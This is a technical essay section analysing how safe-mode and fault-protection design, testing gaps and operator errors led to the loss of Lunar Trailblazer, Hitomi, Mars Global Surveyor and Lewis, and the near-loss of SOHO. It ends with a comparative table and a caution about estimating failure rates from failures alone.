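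### How Lunar Trailblazer ran out of power

Controllers made contact with the spacecraft about an hour after launch, according to JPL's *NASA’s Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025). They lost its signal roughly 11 hours later. The board reconstructed these events:

1. Fault protection detected a voltage in the power system above its limit. The voltage was safe, but engineers had set the limit too low. The same false alarm occurred three more times.
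2. The power supply then probably reset itself and cut the power to the radio. The main computer restarted, and controllers lost contact for about 12 minutes.
3. Safe mode moved the solar arrays to a stored position, which faced away from the Sun because of a sign error. Controllers discovered the error and corrected the arrays' position, but not the values in permanent memory, so each later reset restored the error.
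4. At the second false alarm, the response should have stopped the safe-mode sequence before sending its own commands. The command meant to do this was incompatible with the flight software. Both sequences then sent commands to the arrays, and the computer restarted again.
5. After two more false alarms, the power supply apparently reset again and opened all its switches, which turned off the radio. The main computer kept running this time, so the settings in its communication software no longer matched the state of the radio.
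6. For four hours, ground stations could detect the radio's carrier, the plain signal that normally carries data. Controllers had commands ready to turn the arrays towards the Sun and correct both safe mode and the voltage limit, but the misconfigured radio could neither receive commands nor send data.
7. On its third restart, the radio finally had the right configuration. The spacecraft lost power within five minutes.

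On Lunar Trailblazer, false alarms led to resets that turned the solar arrays away from the Sun. If the spacecraft's safe mode had worked, the false alarms would mainly have interrupted the mission.

The sign error arose because the hardware document defined a positive angle as a clockwise turn of the array, but the commands treated it as counter-clockwise. The engineers who wrote the commands had defined the axis of rotation as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of into it. An array that needed to turn 90 degrees clockwise would therefore turn 90 degrees counter-clockwise and end up 180 degrees off, which is the error NPR reports. If it had needed to turn only 30 degrees, it would have ended up 60 degrees off and still produced half its full power.

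The spacecraft also used up the restarts that fault protection allowed. The limit was meant to prevent endless restarts, but it became what NASA's board calls a "dead-end" because the spacecraft reached it before controllers had corrected the faults that caused the restarts.

### What the tests missed

An end-to-end test of the solar arrays should have caught the sign error before launch. In this test, the final flight software moves the arrays with the commands it will use in space, and engineers check which way the arrays face. The project had listed the test as mandatory, but nobody completed it with the final software and commands.

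Lockheed Martin tested the motors and found that each array turned clockwise in response to a positive command, as the hardware document specified. Someone also noted that the two arrays turned in opposite directions, but the team closed the note with the explanation that the software accounted for the difference. The test did not check whether safe-mode commands used the same definition of positive.

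Just before shipping the spacecraft to the launch site, the team loaded a new safe-mode configuration. The final launch trajectory had arrived late, and on that trajectory the star tracker, a camera used to determine the spacecraft's orientation from the stars, would not have worked as planned. The team ran a shortened test of the new configuration, but the spacecraft was by then mounted in a way that kept the arrays from moving.

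A power specialist had worked out and written down the correct voltage limit, but the new value never reached the final fault-protection documents or the software. The team had also seen the power supply reset itself during ground tests. They had not found the cause and had too little time to replace the power system, so they relied on fault protection to deal with the resets.

The structure of the fault protection made these errors harder to contain. The system combined a commercial software package with stored command sequences, and Lockheed Martin did not examine what would happen when several sequences ran at once. The board also criticises the design for having two parallel authorities that could put the spacecraft into a safe state. A Simplex design avoids this conflict because a single decision module determines which controller is in command.

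Engineers had also adapted Lunar Trailblazer's fault protection from a design for a spacecraft with spare equipment. Lunar Trailblazer had none, so a restart could only return control to the same equipment, whereas a restart on a spacecraft with a spare computer can transfer control to the spare.

### Whether one fault alone would have ended the mission

The board concludes that "any single anomaly could have been recoverable given enough time", and the record supports this. Controllers turned the arrays back towards the Sun while they had a working radio. The radio eventually restarted correctly, so they could have waited for it if the battery had been charged.

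But the condition "given enough time" matters, because controllers must finish every other repair before the battery runs out while the solar arrays point away from the Sun. Suppose the battery lasts six hours without sunlight and controllers need two hours to diagnose and correct each fault. They can correct any one of four faults in time, but correcting all four takes eight hours.

Lunar Trailblazer's controllers were also poorly prepared to handle several faults at once. They had no formal anomaly response team and no clear leader when the anomalies began, and some worked shifts of more than 24 hours. The controllers from JPL and Caltech lacked a full list of the spacecraft's commands, and the software did not show how many commands it had received. According to the board, a power specialist who looked at the battery's charge before the first loss of signal would have seen a serious warning.

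The faults also had a common cause, which was the project's shortage of time and money. Before launch, Lockheed Martin accepted 11 risks from test failures whose causes it had not confirmed. An estimate that treated the faults as independent would therefore have put the chance of their occurring together much too low.

For several months afterwards, observatories and volunteers around the world listened for the spacecraft. According to JPL, the team's models showed that the solar arrays might receive more sunlight as the spacecraft drifted far beyond the Moon, perhaps enough to recharge the batteries and for it to turn on its radio. NASA ended the mission on 31 July 2025.

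### Hitomi's thrusters

This problem also affects expensive missions. Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne Japanese X-ray telescope with a large international science team, broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The Japanese space agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (JAXA, 2016) traces the break-up to an error in the satellite's estimate of its own rotation, followed by a safe mode that made the spacecraft spin.

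After a turn towards a new target, the software calculated a correction for the satellite's gyroscopes, the sensors that measure rotation. The correction was briefly too large, as often happened, and data from the star tracker should have reduced it. This time, the tracker stopped supplying data for a few minutes. The software therefore calculated that the motionless satellite was turning at 21.7 degrees per hour, and the reaction wheels turned it in the opposite direction to compensate.

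The tracker soon recovered, but the software rejected any reading that differed from its estimate by more than 1 degree. The difference grew by 21.7 degrees per hour, so it passed that limit in less than three minutes, and the software then rejected the only measurement that could have corrected the estimate.

A Sun sensor could also have revealed the error. It measured accurately only up to 20 degrees, while the satellite could normally point up to 30 degrees from the Sun, so the designers left it out of the safe-mode trigger to avoid needless interruptions to the observations. The trigger used the software's estimate of the Sun's direction instead. The satellite turned further from the Sun for almost six hours while the estimate showed nothing wrong.

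Safe mode started because the reaction wheels had reached their limit. It used thrusters whose settings had been wrong for 27 days, since controllers changed them after the satellite extended a long boom that altered its balance. An operator at a support company did not know to enter certain negative numbers as positive ones, and the software tool had no manual. The company never ran the new settings through its simulator because the spoken request for the test did not explain its purpose. JAXA ordered the upload without checking that the test had been done.

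Before safe mode began, the satellite was turning so slowly that a full rotation would have taken more than 16 hours. Because of the wrong signs, the thrusters pushed in the positive direction even when safe mode called for a negative push, so the satellite spun faster. According to JAXA's simulations, the boom would snap off at between 90 and 125 degrees per second, and the solar panels at about 150. Both panels probably broke off at the base about half an hour after safe mode began.

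### Mars Global Surveyor's battery

Hitomi's safe mode failed to carry out the right manoeuvre. Mars Global Surveyor reached the attitude its safe mode called for, but that attitude was unsafe. The orbiter stopped communicating in November 2006, after years of operation at Mars.

NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to a harmless difference between two copies of an antenna setting. In September 2005, controllers updated the main antenna's safe-mode pointing direction in both redundant control systems, but with slightly different precision. When they tried to make the copies identical in June 2006, they wrote the new value to the wrong memory address. This disabled the limits on a solar array's movement and corrupted the antenna's safe-mode direction.

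Neither error had a visible effect for five months. On 2 November, a routine command drove the array against its mechanical stop. Fault protection treated the array as stuck and put the spacecraft into safe mode. In the new attitude, sunlight fell directly on one of the two batteries, which overheated. The power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. The other battery could not power the spacecraft alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.

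The antenna error kept controllers from finding out. The spacecraft was correctly oriented to communicate with Earth, but its antenna pointed elsewhere. The same upload had caused both this error and the false alarm.

The choice of attitude was a separate design weakness. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* notes that the safety response did not check whether the orientation was thermally safe. A proof that safe mode always reached its intended attitude would have held here without exposing the problem, because the definition of a safe state covered the direction of the Sun but not the temperature of the battery.

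### SOHO's gyroscopes

SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, had a safe mode that ran on a fixed electronic circuit independent of its main computer, much as the baseline in System-Level Simplex runs on separate hardware. SOHO still lost control of its orientation in June 1998. NASA/ESA (1998) found that nothing on board had malfunctioned and traced the loss to errors by the ground team.

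Safe mode needed Gyro A to measure the spacecraft's roll rate, while Gyro B provided the alarm for excessive roll. On 24 June, a modified command procedure switched off Gyro A to reduce wear. The procedure should also have enabled a function to restart Gyro A when safe mode began, but the person who modified it left out this step. A different procedure left Gyro B on the wrong setting, so it indicated a roll rate 20 times the actual rate and triggered safe mode.

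Controllers corrected Gyro B but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped. When they began the recovery, the software subtracted Gyro A's usual drift from a reading of zero and calculated a slow roll that did not exist. At the drift rate controllers had entered, the calculated error grew to about 0.15 degrees in 15 minutes. The thrusters then fired to correct it and set the spacecraft rolling. Because Gyro A still read zero, the thrusters kept firing until Gyro B triggered safe mode again 44 seconds later.

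The controllers now had one gyro showing no roll and another showing some. They quickly decided that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off, although its reading was correct. When they tried the recovery again, the roll built up for almost four minutes before a different check triggered safe mode. By then safe mode could no longer stabilise the spacecraft, and contact ended five minutes later.

The designers intended safe mode to give controllers at least 48 hours to find a fault. The controllers were trying to keep to a compressed schedule, so they began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. They could have prevented the loss at any point over more than five hours by checking whether Gyro A was spinning. The stored data from just before each entry into safe mode would have shown this, but nobody looked at them.

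SOHO is the only one of these five spacecraft that engineers recovered. ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) reported in December that all the spacecraft's instruments were collecting data again, although it no longer had a spare roll gyro.

### Lewis's unstable attitude

NASA launched Lewis, a small technology satellite, on 23 August 1997 and lost contact with it three days later. Unlike SOHO's safe mode, which would have worked with a spinning gyro, Lewis's was flawed even when all the satellite's equipment worked.

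NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) explains that safe mode had to keep one axis of the satellite pointed at the Sun for at least 72 hours without help. The designers chose the intermediate axis, the one whose moment of inertia (a measure of how hard it is to turn an object about an axis) is neither the largest nor the smallest. Rotation about this axis is unstable, which is why a book thrown with a spin about its intermediate axis begins to tumble.

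If the three moments of inertia are *I*₁ < *I*₂ < *I*₃ and the object rotates about the intermediate axis at a rate Ω, a small wobble at first grows roughly as e^(σ*t*), where

σ = Ω √((*I*₂ − *I*₁)(*I*₃ − *I*₂) / (*I*₁*I*₃))

For moments of inertia in the ratio 2:3:4 and a rotation of 1 degree per second, the wobble would grow tenfold about every six minutes. (These numbers are illustrative, not Lewis's own.) Thrusters can counteract this, but only if the software has enough information about the rotation. Lewis relied on a single two-axis gyro, which could not measure rotation about the axis that pointed at the Sun.

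The Lewis spacecraft reused a design from an earlier mission. NASA's *Misapplication of Heritage Systems, Subsystems and Validation Tools on the Lewis Spacecraft* (1998) calls this reuse technically invalid and notes that nobody had tested for the instability that appeared in safe mode.

On 25 August, controllers found Lewis in an uncontrolled attitude with its battery 43% discharged. They restored it to the Sun-pointing mode and confirmed that it was stable for four hours, a short test for a mode that had to work for 72 hours. The mission had only one crew, which then went off duty for about nine hours.

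While the ground crew was away, Lewis's thrusters fired so often that the processor disabled them and transferred control to a backup processor with its own set of thrusters. The backup disabled those for the same reason. Lewis drifted into a flat spin with its solar arrays edge-on to the Sun. The battery was 72% discharged when the crew discovered this, and 82% discharged by the next contact. During that contact, which lasted about five minutes, the crew sent three short thruster commands to slow the spin. Only the first worked, because they had addressed the other two incorrectly.

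### What failed in each case

In the table, "trigger" means the condition that started safe mode, and "settings" means the stored values and configurations that safe mode relied on. A "shared cause" is one that disabled or gave false information to more than one layer of protection.

| Spacecraft | Trigger | Baseline | Settings | Shared cause | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Trailblazer | False voltage alarms | Arrays turned away from the Sun | Wrong voltage limit and array position | Power resets restored the wrong array position and disrupted the radio | Correction not saved in permanent memory |
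| Hitomi | Too late, because it ignored the Sun sensor | Thrusters increased the spin | Wrong signs in the thruster settings | Controller and trigger used the same wrong estimate | Missed warning signs during three contacts |
| Mars Global Surveyor | False "stuck array" fault | Attitude overheated a battery | Two overwritten values | One upload caused the false fault and mispointed the antenna | No chance to respond after the antenna error |
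| SOHO | First alarm false, second correct | No working roll gyro | Gyro restart not enabled | Stopped gyro misled both safe mode and the recovery | Working gyro switched off |
| Lewis | No error identified | Unstable axis, with no measurement of rotation about it | No error identified | Both sets of thrusters served the same flawed design | No crew on duty during the spin |

For Lunar Trailblazer, Mars Global Surveyor and SOHO, the first trigger was a false alarm. In earlier examples, false alarms mostly wasted time. Here they switched spacecraft that could still have worked to a faulty baseline controller. Fewer false alarms would therefore have made these spacecraft safer and let them do more science.

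On four of the five spacecraft, someone had changed the safe mode without fully testing the result. Only Lewis's failure came entirely from the original design. A safety proof for a baseline controller assumes particular settings, so engineers must recheck the proof when they change a thruster setting or a procedure that switches off a gyro. After losing Hitomi, JAXA adopted a similar rule that operators should normally use settings verified before launch and should test any others in a simulator or something comparable before sending them.

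Independent measurements could also have limited the damage. JAXA recommends that a spacecraft without star tracker data use other evidence, such as its Sun sensor or the power from its solar panels, to decide whether to enter safe mode. For a later satellite, JAXA was developing a way to find the Sun from the panels' power output. A similar check on Lunar Trailblazer could have detected that the arrays were producing too little power, whatever angle the software had calculated. The spacecraft would still have needed a response that worked despite the sign error, such as turning the arrays until the power rose.

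These five cases cannot show how often safe mode fails, because this section includes only failures. Five failures would be a rate of one in 200 if spacecraft had entered safe mode 1,000 times, but one in 20 if they had entered it 100 times. The 240 recorded events on interplanetary spacecraft cannot be used as the total, because Hitomi and Lewis orbited the Earth. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to count every entry into safe mode by a defined group of spacecraft, including the uneventful ones.

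The table also cannot show which causes are most common. Investigators can explain a loss only if the spacecraft sent enough data before it stopped transmitting, and agencies do not always publish their findings. NASA gave the Lunar Trailblazer report to NPR in response to a freedom-of-information request. Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* notes that NASA had not announced the findings itself more than six months after the report's date.
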